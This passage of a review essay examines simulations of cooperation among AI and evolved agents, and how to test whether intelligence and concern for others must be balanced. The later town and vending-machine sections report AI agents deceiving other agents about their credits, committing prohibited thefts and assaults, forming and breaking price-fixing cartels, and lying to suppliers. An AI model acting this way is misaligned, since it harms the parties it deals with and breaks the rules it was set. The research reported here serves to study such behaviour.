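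The coin-flippers aim for the right number on average, but sometimes too many turn up by chance. More than two turn up in about 32% of rounds with two chargers, and more than five in about 36% of rounds with five. They therefore do better than the blocs when chargers are scarce and worse when they are plentiful.

Identical models that learn do badly under scarcity because they can all move together. If one agent acting alone adds 1 to the variance of demand, a bloc of three adds 9 and a herd of seven adds 49. Blocs of three, three and one add 19 in total, compared with 7 for seven independent agents. Tribes limit the size of the blocs, and adding tribes to diverse agents that learned reduced overload by about 12 percentage points with two chargers.

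The comparison is not entirely fair to the sophisticated agents, because the coin-flippers have the correct ratio built in and the other agents never see the capacity. With one charger, coin-flippers would overload it in about 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for the agents with tribes, and some of that gap probably comes from the missing information. Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely", because the followers in the tribal population won 84% of rounds when there was one charger. But when nearly every round overloads, agents win by holding back. Those followers probably won by staying away from the charger, which does little for an agent that needs to charge its battery.

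"Intelligence" here means diversity, learning and awareness of other agents, and the language models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) provides more direct evidence about ability, using much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a similar game. The agents often did worse than they would have by flipping coins, and more capable agents increased the rate of failure.

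Neither study provides much evidence about values. Concern for others might not have helped, because a driver who wants everyone to get a fair turn still has to guess which of the other six will stay at home.

### Copying the successful

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant playing games for them. A language model described a strategy in words, then wrote it as a program that made the moves. The researchers prompted the model for either a Selfish strategy or a Collective one, which they described with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

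The assistants played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. The first was a public goods game, in which the group's contributions double. In the second, the collective risk game, a group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. Everyone then gets 2 points, and anyone who didn't contribute has an extra point. In the third, members share a resource such as a forest, and each takes either an equal share of the stock or half that share. The resource grows back if everyone takes half a share, but is permanently depleted if everyone takes a full share in the same round.

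In each generation, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Higher payoffs made copying more likely, but only mildly. A user copied someone with the same payoff half the time, and the largest possible gap raised this to 73%. These were the results at the end of 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest:

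| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Part of the effect of group size comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, each unit that a player contributes returns 0.5 to that player in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. By the formula for concern in public goods games, a player would contribute in a single round if α were above 0.33 in the small group or above 0.49 in the large one.

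Imitation adds a second effect, which Willis and colleagues think explains why cooperation partly survived in groups of four. If half of all users have Collective assistants, then in about one of every 16 groups of four, all the members have one. Those groups earn a lot, so other users copy their members. A group of 64 with only Collective assistants would effectively never occur. Nearly all large groups have a similar mix, and the selfish members of a mixed group usually earn more than the others, so users who copy the best earners end up copying selfish members.

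A defector is also easier to respond to in a small group. Each strategy received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. One defector among four noticeably changes that number, and a strategy can stop cooperating in response, but one among 64 hardly changes it.

The collective risk game has a different problem, because contributions above the threshold are wasted. Groups did best when about half their assistants were Collective, and adding more lowered welfare because those assistants kept contributing when they didn't need to. The Collective assistants lacked a way to coordinate, so this result is not clear support for the balance thesis, even though more concern made the group worse off. An assistant that cared about the group and could predict the others' contributions would hold back when the threshold would be met without it. A lack of coordination may also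 have limited Gemini's strategies in the shared-resource game, where groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when every assistant was Collective.

The experiment's results can be attributed to instructions and imitation, but it provides little evidence about the effect of ability, because all three models were small and used little reasoning, and the researchers did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model. The same instructions also produced different behaviour in different models. Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more in the public goods game than the other models' did, except in the last round, and groups made up entirely of them still did fairly well. Groups of GPT's Selfish strategies earned almost the lowest total possible. Yet imitation in groups of 64 left 65% of users with GPT's Selfish strategies and 16% with Gemini's.

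### Handing decisions to agents

Users in that model choose an assistant to play for them, but people might instead keep making their own decisions while agents replace some of the people around them. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) modelled this with 1,024 simulated players in five-player public goods games. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring over 10,000 generations. Hintze and Adami varied ρ, the share of each player's neighbours that were agents, and tried three rules for the agents' behaviour.

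Under the first rule, agents always contributed, which raised total contributions but did not make players more willing to contribute. Each unit contributed still returns only k/n, the multiplier divided by the group size. In a group of five, a player therefore recovers their contribution only if k is at least 5, however generous the agents are.

Under the second rule, each player controlled the agents nearby. Players evolved to make their agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves, unless k was high enough that a player gained by contributing. Players benefited from their agents' contributions without giving up anything, because the agents supplied those contributions themselves.

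Only the third rule changed what the players did. Each agent copied the player, so a player who contributed could expect ρ(n − 1) agents to contribute as well. One unit then returns

k × (1 + ρ(n − 1)) ÷ n,

and contributing pays when

k ≥ n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)).

In groups of five, the multiplier needed falls from 5 with no agents to 1.67 when half the neighbours are agents, and to 1 when all are. The agents have the same effect as the sorting in Hamilton's rule, where helpers tend to meet other helpers. They also copy refusals, so a player who gives nothing ends up among agents that give nothing.

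The university's press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), describes the agents as overriding "natural human greed". But the study had no human participants, and its simulated players never became less selfish, because contributing came to serve their own interests. The result also assumes that agents can see and copy a player's behaviour perfectly.

Delegation looks more hopeful in experiments with real people than it does under the second rule. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes studies in which people cooperated more when they delegated their decisions to autonomous agents. Delegating seems to have worked as a commitment, because people could not change course mid-game when someone else's behaviour annoyed them. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, put three people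 and a bot in a repeated public goods game. They conclude that cooperation in such groups depends on how members behave and little on whether a member is a person or an AI. It is therefore at least plausible that people would respond to agents that mirror them.

### Moral hunter-gatherers

Hintze and Adami's players differ only in how likely they are to contribute. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, gave language-model agents more complicated dispositions and put them in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, talked, robbed and fought. They could also have children, who inherited their dispositions.

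Each run began with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents helped anyone, even those who exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who treated others the same way, kin-focused agents helped their families, and selfish agents helped nobody. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive a run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
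|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful. They accepted help from universal agents and used their surplus for their children, until the family was large enough to support itself. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents formed hunting groups that left out free-riders. Selfish agents attacked one another because each saw the others as rivals.

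Universal agents survived every run in which types were hidden. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the burden of moral judgement. Reciprocal agents had to work out whom to trust and sometimes mistook a cooperator for a selfish agent. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and others were unlikely to mistake them for enemies. Their survival is a counterexample to models in which unconditional helpers always lose to exploiters, although it comes from only four runs.

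The results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that selfishness is strongly disfavoured in every setting. When food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Each setting was run only four times, so the difference between two survivals and three could easily be chance. The researchers also handicapped selfish agents by defining them as having children but not feeding them. Newborns started with little health and usually needed food from a parent, so a selfish family could die out regardless of how its members treated strangers.

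Prompts set the agents' dispositions, and in the main experiments GPT-5-mini ran all of them. Differences between the types are therefore evidence about the instructed values and how well they suited the environment, not about ability. Zhou and colleagues also tried removing agents' memory or planning, but they report only how well these agents stuck to their assigned type. Knowing which types survived would be more informative, since better planning might help selfish agents stop fighting one another, or help them exploit everyone else.

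### Fifteen days in a simulated town

The start-up Emergence AI varied the model but kept the instructions the same across five simulated towns, each with ten agents, which ran for 15 days. The agents could move between more than 40 places, vote on laws, publish blogs and trade credits. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it reached zero. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

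Four towns used a single model and the fifth used all four. The crime figures below come from the company's May 2026 report, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. The figures for deception come from a later paper with the same title by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who checked suspected lies against the towns' records:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
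| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

(The later paper gives 237 crimes for the mixed town.)

Low crime did not ensure survival. All ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but all died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. An agent may harm nobody and still fail to help itself or others. GPT-5-mini did better in Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer simulation, where the population grew from eight to an average of about 12 when food was plentiful. The earlier deaths therefore don't show that the model is simply too weak to live in a society. The hunter-gatherers had a handbook explaining how their world worked and separate steps for planning and checking their decisions.

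The agents in the peaceful town told the most confirmed lies, although the title of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, is a natural reading of the crime figures. Typically, an agent asked several others for help, claiming that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the records showed that it had credits left. A lie to five agents counted as five deceptions, so the total of 18 overstates the number of separate episodes.

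The prompts also encouraged some of the crimes. They told every agent that it could regain "influence" by punching or intimidating others, but also that physical violence was criminal. The agent titled conflict mediator had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". The total number of crimes is therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave in an ordinary job.

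All the towns had the same instructions, so the differences between them probably reflect the models. But the models differ in both ability and training, and the study can't separate their effects. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models instead of each company's best. They report figures from one run per town, though they say repeated runs followed similar patterns. They do not present the results as a ranking of the models.

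The mixed town gives some evidence that agents' behaviour depends on their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. All three were by an agent called Kade, who threatened a Gemini agent called Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home.

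Emergence AI calls this normative drift, meaning that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Retaliation explains Kade's behaviour at least as well. It might also explain some of the change in the Grok agents, whose own town fell into chains of punches, threats and thefts. They may have had fewer neighbours who hit back in the mixed town.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, gave its agents a more openly competitive goal. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year, and the one with the most money at the end won. According to TechFeed, the agents could email, trade with and pay one another. They knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models.

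Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The sellers faced a social dilemma. Suppose 90 customers each buy one drink from the cheapest of three machines, and divide equally if the prices are the same. At $2.15, each seller makes a profit of $19.50. A seller who charged one cent less than the others would get all 90 customers and make $57.60.

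GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000. Kimi K3 made about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Claude's balance as $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine without rivals.)

Breaking this agreement was not necessarily bad for society. Sellers who fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense, and GPT-5.6 Sol's betrayal made drinks slightly cheaper. The cartel would look like a success only if we counted the welfare of the three sellers and ignored their customers.

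The goal of making money encourages this behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because other models with the same goal behaved differently. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was less inclined to join cartels than earlier Claude models but also performed worse.

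That result suggests that good behaviour may cost an agent money, though not always. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while its Claude rival lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman stands to gain from the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. If those results are right, a capable agent could win this competition without cheating.

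All these comparisons change the model and keep the goal the same, so they show that models respond differently to an instruction to make money. To learn how much the instruction matters, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with a goal that also included the welfare of its customers or rivals.

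## How to test whether intelligence and empathy must be balanced

The balance thesis is about how ability and concern combine, so a test has to vary both. Running one model with several goals would only show how much concern matters at that model's level of ability. Researchers also have to choose among at least three meanings of "balance".

### Three meanings of balance

The mildest claim is that a society needs a minimum of concern, beyond which more makes little difference. Another is that ability and concern are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. The strongest is that welfare has a peak, so too much of either trait leaves a society worse off.

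| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Welfare is low when α is near 0, rises at some level and then stays flat | Societies with α = 0 do as well as any other |
| Complements | Extra ability raises welfare more when α is high than when it is low | Extra ability is worth the same or less when α is high |
| Peak | Welfare is highest at a middle level of α or ability and clearly lower at both ends | Welfare is highest at the top of the range |

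Even a peak at some value of α would not show that intelligence and empathy must be in proportion. If the best α were 0.5 at every level of ability, a society would need the same moderate concern however intelligent its members were. Evidence that the two traits are complements would support the claim that they must be balanced only if extra ability actually did harm at low α.

### A worked example

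A small model illustrates how ability and concern might combine, though its numbers are invented, so it is not evidence about any real society. Everyone has the same ability q and the same concern α. Each person can help one other person, in which case the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4q. Each person can also take from one other person, in which case the taker gains q and the victim loses 2q. Greater ability therefore makes people better at both helping and harming.

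A person helps if 4αq is above 1, or equivalently if α is above 1/(4q). This is the usual threshold c/b, with a benefit that grows with ability. A person takes if q is greater than 2αq, that is, when α is below 0.5. Helping adds 4q − 1 to average welfare, and taking subtracts q.

| Concern | Welfare at q = 0.5 | Welfare at q = 1 | Effect of doubling ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
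| α = 0.3 | −0.5 | 2 | +2.5 |
| α = 0.6 | 1 | 3 | +2 |

At α = 0.1, people only take, and greater ability lets them do more damage. At α = 0.3, they still take, but doubling their ability makes help valuable enough that they start helping too, which rescues the society. At α = 0.6, they help without taking, and greater ability makes everyone richer.

An experiment on this society could easily mislead, because the result depends on which values of α and q it compares. Researchers who compared α = 0.1 with α = 0.6 would find that the traits are complements, because doubling ability lowers welfare in the first case and raises it in the second. Researchers who compared 0.3 with 0.6 would find the opposite, because ability is worth more at 0.3. At α = 0.3, welfare falls to about −0.83 as ability q rises, then jumps to 1.5 once q passes 0.83 and people begin to help. Even at α = 0.1, people would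 start helping if q rose above 2.5.

More able people in this model also need less concern before they will help, since the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when q doubles. The concern needed to stop them from taking stays at 0.5. It would rise with ability only if ability increased the taker's gain faster than the victim's loss.

### When concern does harm

Concern can lower welfare in this model, but only when α is above 1. At q = 0.2, helping takes 1 from the helper and provides a benefit of only 0.8. Someone with α = 3 values that benefit at 2.4, so they help, and average welfare is −0.2. Someone with α = 1 would not help, and welfare would be 0.

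More generally, a person with an α of 1 or less will give up one unit only if they expect others to gain more than one in total. Their sacrifice therefore raises total welfare unless they have misjudged it or it has side effects.

Exploiters who prey on unconditional helpers could provide such a side effect. Suppose q is 1 and everyone has an α of 0.6 and helps a random person. A few people with α = 0 then arrive. Each newcomer saves 1 by not helping and gains 1 by taking, so newcomers average 2 more than everyone else. If people copy whoever earns most, exploiters replace the carers and average welfare falls from 3 to −1. If the carers could recognise exploiters and help only one another, they would average 2 more than the exploiters. As in repeated games, the damage comes from helping unconditionally, so to support a peak, an experiment would have to show that people with more concern find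 it harder to refuse to help exploiters.

In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024) used Sugarscape to look for a peak. Sugarscape is a simulated society whose agents gather sugar and spice on a grid and can trade, have children and kill one another. Each run began with 250 agents and lasted up to 5,000 steps. Agents weighted their own happiness by a selfishness factor s and each neighbour's by 1 − s, so α equals (1 − s)/s. The researchers tested 101 values of s, each with 100 random starting conditions.

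| Selfishness s | Equivalent α | Societies that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No weight on self | 67% |
| 0.01–0.05 | 99 to 19 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.76–0.80 | 0.32 to 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 0.16 to 0.11 | 21% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 0.10 to 0.05 | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | 62% |

Pure altruists often died because they would starve to spare their neighbours a small inconvenience. Giving themselves a weight of 1% prevented most of their extinctions, and survival hardly changed between an α of 99 and an α of 0.25. These results suggest a minimum level of self-interest more than an optimal balance, although Kremer-Herman and Gupta conclude that a society must balance greed and generosity.

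*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar drop among pairs of learning agents. Mutual cooperation rose as the agents' selfishness coefficient was lowered from 0.9 to 0.1, but fell sharply when the coefficient became extremely small. In both studies, the drop appeared when agents gave almost no weight to their own interests.

### Giving learning agents a level of concern

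All the Sugarscape agents followed the same decision procedure, so the experiment did not test the effect of intelligence. With reinforcement learning, researchers can vary intelligence by changing the network and empathy by changing the reward.

One way to set concern is through social value orientation, a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, included it in a fast software suite of nine social dilemmas. Each agent has a target angle, θ(target), between 0° for an individualist and 90° for an altruist. The software compares the target with the actual division of rewards,

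θ(actual) = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward),

and the agent learns to maximise

U = r − w × |θ(target) − θ(actual)|.

Here r is the agent's own reward, and w sets how much utility the agent loses for missing its target angle. If an agent earns 4 while the others average 1, the actual angle is about 14°. An agent with a target of 45° then loses utility for missing it by 31°.

An agent with a 45° target wants equal shares, which isn't quite concern for others because it can mean wanting them to have less. If the same agent earned 1 while the others averaged 4, the angle would be 76° and the gap would again be 31°, this time because the others earned too much.

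Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a formula that is closer to concern:

U = r × cos θ + (average reward of the others) × sin θ.

Dividing by cos θ leaves the agent's own reward plus tan θ times the others' average. The concern weight α is therefore tan θ, which is 1 at 45° and about 0.25 at 14°. A test of the balance thesis should use this version and keep the target-angle version as a check.

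The choice of formula can reverse a conclusion. In the game Clean Up, agents eat apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. With target angles, total returns rose from almost nothing at 22.5° to 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°, so more altruism looked better throughout. Guo and colleagues also tried a scheme in which agents exchange part of their rewards, so that α is simply the weight each agent puts on every other agent's reward. These are the average returns in three of the games:

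| Game | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coins, where an agent can collect its partner's coins at the partner's expense, returns level off at 0.5, as the minimum claim predicts. In Clean Up, returns peak and then fall. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when an agent gives them away, returns keep rising. Researchers who used only one of these games could have reached any of three different conclusions about concern, depending on which game they chose.

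The peak in Clean Up may occur because the agents' ability is limited. Guo and colleagues suggest that when agents share all their rewards, each has trouble learning which of its actions produced them, and some leave the work to others. If so, high concern should hurt more capable learners less, and the peak should move towards α = 1 as networks grow. Testing this requires varying both ability and concern.

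### Crossing ability with concern

A reasonable experiment would combine four network sizes with six values of α (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2) in four games. Most of these values are below 1 because the thresholds in simple models are too. Skill should make aggression easier in some of the games and teamwork easier in others. Leibo and colleagues' Gathering and Wolfpack would be suitable, since larger networks made selfish agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their experiment in effect tested only α = 0.

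A larger network can learn more slowly, so each agent should also play alone, for example by collecting apples, to confirm that the larger networks are more capable.

The quantity to measure is the interaction between the traits:

(gain in welfare from ability at high α) − (gain in welfare from ability at low α).

In the worked example, the interaction is 2 − (−0.5), or 2.5, when the two levels of α are 0.6 and 0.1, but −0.5 when they are 0.6 and 0.3. Because even the sign can depend on which levels are compared, researchers should publish welfare for every combination, not just a single interaction figure.

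Testing for an interaction also requires many training runs with different random seeds, because the estimate combines the noise from four averages. In Clean Up, returns at α = 0.5 and 0.75 had standard deviations of 340 and 410. If the standard deviation were 400 in all four cells, an experiment would need about 23 seeds per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 470, the difference between the average returns at those two α values.

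With 25 seeds, the full design would take 2,400 training runs. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of a simple game such as Coins take under three hours on one graphics processor, versus about 150 hours on an older setup. At three hours a run, 30 processors would finish in ten days, although larger networks and harder games would take longer.

### Keeping ability from changing concern

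Using the same α in two agents' rewards doesn't guarantee that they end up with the same concern for others. A small network might never learn that its actions affect anyone else, and so behave selfishly whatever its reward.

To check for this, training could sometimes give agents a choice that takes no skill, such as whether to give up 1 point so that a partner gets 2, 3, 4 or more. An agent with α = 0.3 should decline when the partner would get 3 points and accept when the partner would get 4. If small and large networks switch at the same point, ability has probably not changed their concern for the partner, and a difference in the main game is more likely to reflect competence than willingness.

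Concern can also change during an experiment if agents adjust it. Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025), in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, let Sugarscape agents become slightly more selfish whenever their food reserves shrank and slightly less selfish otherwise. This reduced extinctions from 89 in 200 to 26 among societies that began as egoists, but raised them from none to 13 among societies that began with equal regard. Under such a rule, abler foragers would become less selfish because they were better fed, so an experiment that varied ability would also vary concern.

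Researchers usually set a language-model agent's concern for others through instructions, which a less capable model may follow badly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 guess each simulated hunter-gatherer's moral type from its behaviour, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 78% when they removed the agents' memory. Societies with and without memory therefore also differed in how faithfully their members acted on their values, which would confound a comparison of their welfare.

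### Mixed societies and newcomers

Real societies contain people with different levels of concern for others, and the mixture can matter as much as the average. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In the game Clean Up, populations of pure altruists earned 564 on average, and the rewards were concentrated among a few agents. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939. In the other game, an apple harvest, the pure altruists earned more than the mixed populations, 1,553 compared with 1,168.

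These comparisons changed both the average angle and the spread, because no uniform population had a target of 75°. A cleaner test would keep the average α at 0.5 and compare a society where everyone has 0.5 with one where half have 0 and half have 1.

Welfare may also depend on whether the abler people are the caring ones or the selfish ones. Suppose that in the worked example half the people have α = 0.1 and half have α = 0.6, while half have q = 0.5 and half have q = 1. Average welfare is 1.25 if the caring people are the abler ones, and 0 if the selfish people are. Average intelligence and average concern are the same in both cases, so a formula based only on those averages would give both societies the same result.

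Researchers could test whether a caring society can withstand exploiters by adapting a procedure from Madhushani and colleagues. They trained agents with a range of angles, stopped them learning, and then trained a selfish newcomer to do as well as it could among them. They then tested the newcomer with partners it had never met, including unconditional cooperators, constant defectors and tit-for-tat players. In some games the newcomer had learned to adapt to its partner, but in the prisoner's dilemma it behaved the same way with everyone and did badly with unfamiliar partners.

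An experiment could send selfish newcomers of each network size into groups at each level of α, and record both the newcomer's gain and the group's total. In some runs, the residents should keep learning so that they can discover that they should refuse. Some runs should also let members copy whoever earns most. If capable exploiters ruined highly caring groups but not moderately caring ones, that would be good evidence for a peak at a moderate level of caring.

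### What to decide in advance

Researchers can reach almost any conclusion about balance if they choose the measure of welfare after seeing the results. In Kremer-Herman and Gupta's simulation, average wealth was highest at the extremes of selfishness and altruism because the poorest agents had died. Total welfare, survival and the position of the worst-off are all defensible measures, but the study plan should name one as the main outcome before the results are in.

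The plan should also specify how to count societies that die out. Kremer-Herman and Jiang report that average selfishness settled at about 0.52 among former egoists and 0.25 among former altruists, but these averages include extinct societies as zeros. Among surviving societies, the averages would be roughly 0.60 and 0.36.

The answer can also depend on whether we measure gains in points or percentages. If ability raises welfare from 100 to 200 at low concern and from 200 to 350 at high concern, the gain at high concern is larger in points (150 versus 100) but smaller as a percentage (75% versus 100%).

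A fair comparison would also tune every level of concern equally, or tune none of them. McKee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both chose the weight w by trying several values on pure altruists and keeping the one that worked best. This is a sensible way to find out what altruists can achieve, but it gives them an advantage over agents with other targets.

### Experiments that have varied both traits

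Albarracin and colleagues come closest to the crossed design. They varied both their agents' concern, λ, and how many rounds one agent in each pair planned ahead, with 20 seeds for each combination. The other agent had the same λ but considered only the current round. These are the shares of rounds in which both cooperated:

| Concern λ | Planning one round | Planning three rounds |
|---|---|---|
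| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 | 52.9% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The small losses from planning further ahead fell mostly on moderately caring pairs. This is weak evidence that concern protects a society from the bad effects of foresight, because agents at λ = 0.7 already cooperated almost all the time, so planning could not raise cooperation much, and at λ = 0.1 planning could not lower it. A useful test needs games in which welfare can either rise or fall. The experiment also varied only foresight, used pairs instead of a society, and measured cooperation rather than welfare.

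The effect of planning further ahead also depended on the payoffs. When agents used a simpler model of their partner, planning four rounds ahead instead of one cut cooperation from 78% to 56% at λ = 0.3. With a weaker temptation to defect, the same change raised cooperation from 17% to 20%.

Albarracin and colleagues also had agents that plan three rounds ahead add up the payoffs from those rounds, without dividing the total by three. Dividing might seem fairer, but it would have brought the totals for different choices closer together, and these agents choose more randomly when the totals are closer. The measure of foresight would then have included the effect of more random choices.

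*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) varied both traits in language models. The agents played 2,700 ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and combined these instructions with six models and five ways of reasoning, some of which involved taking the other player's perspective. They mainly measured how closely the agents matched human norms. Total welfare could not vary much, because any agreement within five rounds paid $10 in total, and even two greedy players agreed 93.7% of the time.

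The paper also shows why researchers should settle the analysis beforehand. In the main analysis, the way of reasoning had effects, but most of them disappeared once the researchers accounted for related games not being independent. In October 2026 they corrected a separate analysis that had included combinations of instruction and strategy no agent used.

### Raising altruists in simulated worlds

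*LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an essay on AI alignment, proposes a more ambitious test of whether altruism lasts as agents become more intelligent. Agents would grow up in sealed simulated societies while human judges scored how closely each agent's actions matched what the others would want. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. Developers would repeat the test as they made the agents more capable, because agents that start out selfish may become altruistic later.

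In the final test, one agent gains power over its whole world. It can sacrifice its own life to revive every other agent and empower them permanently, or it can keep its power and leave them worse off. The developers could then let the losing agents inspect several finished worlds and choose which one to live in. This would measure welfare by the choices of those affected, so researchers would not have to decide how to add up everyone's payoffs.

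The proposal depends on agents not realising they are in a simulation, and ideally they would lack the concepts to suspect it. That rules out language models trained on ordinary human writing, which discusses simulations. The proposal would also have to change to test the balance thesis, because the developers described in the essay would be looking for designs that stay altruistic. A balance experiment would have to deliberately raise some societies with too little concern for others and then make them more intelligent.

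## What models of society can and cannot show about real agents

Even a flawless test of the balance thesis would produce results about simulated agents in a world whose rules the researchers chose. How much we can learn from those results about people or working AI systems depends on whether we use the model to prove that something is possible, to show which way an outcome moves when one factor changes, or to predict what will happen in a real case.

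### Possibility, direction and prediction

A modeller needs only one sound example to prove that something is possible. Neyman's theorem about players with limited memory shows that better reasoning doesn't always help selfish agents cooperate, but not how often real agents are in that position. Fioretti (2020) notes in *The Less Intelligent the Elements, the More Intelligent the Whole* that social scientists first used agent-based models as "sufficiency proofs", which identify the simplest conditions that are enough to produce a pattern. Different conditions might produce the same pattern in the real world.

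A claim about the direction of an effect, such as "longer planning lowers cooperation", needs a controlled comparison. Researchers have to change only how far ahead the agents plan, repeat the simulation from many random starting points, and check that the result holds when they change details that shouldn't matter. They also have to say which games the claim applies to, since larger networks made Leibo and colleagues' agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in another.

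To predict a real case, a model must use measurements from that case and correctly forecast outcomes that the modellers have not yet seen. Johnson's model of seven electric cars could forecast queues at a real car park only if someone measured how the drivers there decide when to charge and then compared the forecasts with later queues.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale for simulations with language-model agents. Their standards are lowest for exploratory studies, higher for claims about why something happens, and highest for claims that guide policy, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast. They argue that even an exploratory result should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

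### Incompatible measures

Studies of this question use "intelligence" for quantities that have little in common. McNally and colleagues counted neurons, Leibo and colleagues enlarged networks, Proto and colleagues gave people a matrices test, Yadav and colleagues used a chatbot ranking, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied a model's reasoning effort. The measures of empathy differ just as much, and include the concern weight α, the viewpoint probability E in the reputation models, and words such as "altruistic" in Willis and colleagues' prompts.

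Tallying the studies in which intelligence raised or lowered cooperation can mislead, because studies measure intelligence in different ways. Suppose that planning further ahead lowers cooperation by ten points and making fewer mistakes raises it by ten. Intelligence would then appear to lower cooperation in a study that measured it by planning depth and raise it in one that measured it by error rate, and the average effect of zero would describe neither result. Statisticians can express each effect per standard deviation of its proxy, but a standard deviation in the number of neurons in an evolved network is not the same quantity as a standard deviation in students' test scores.

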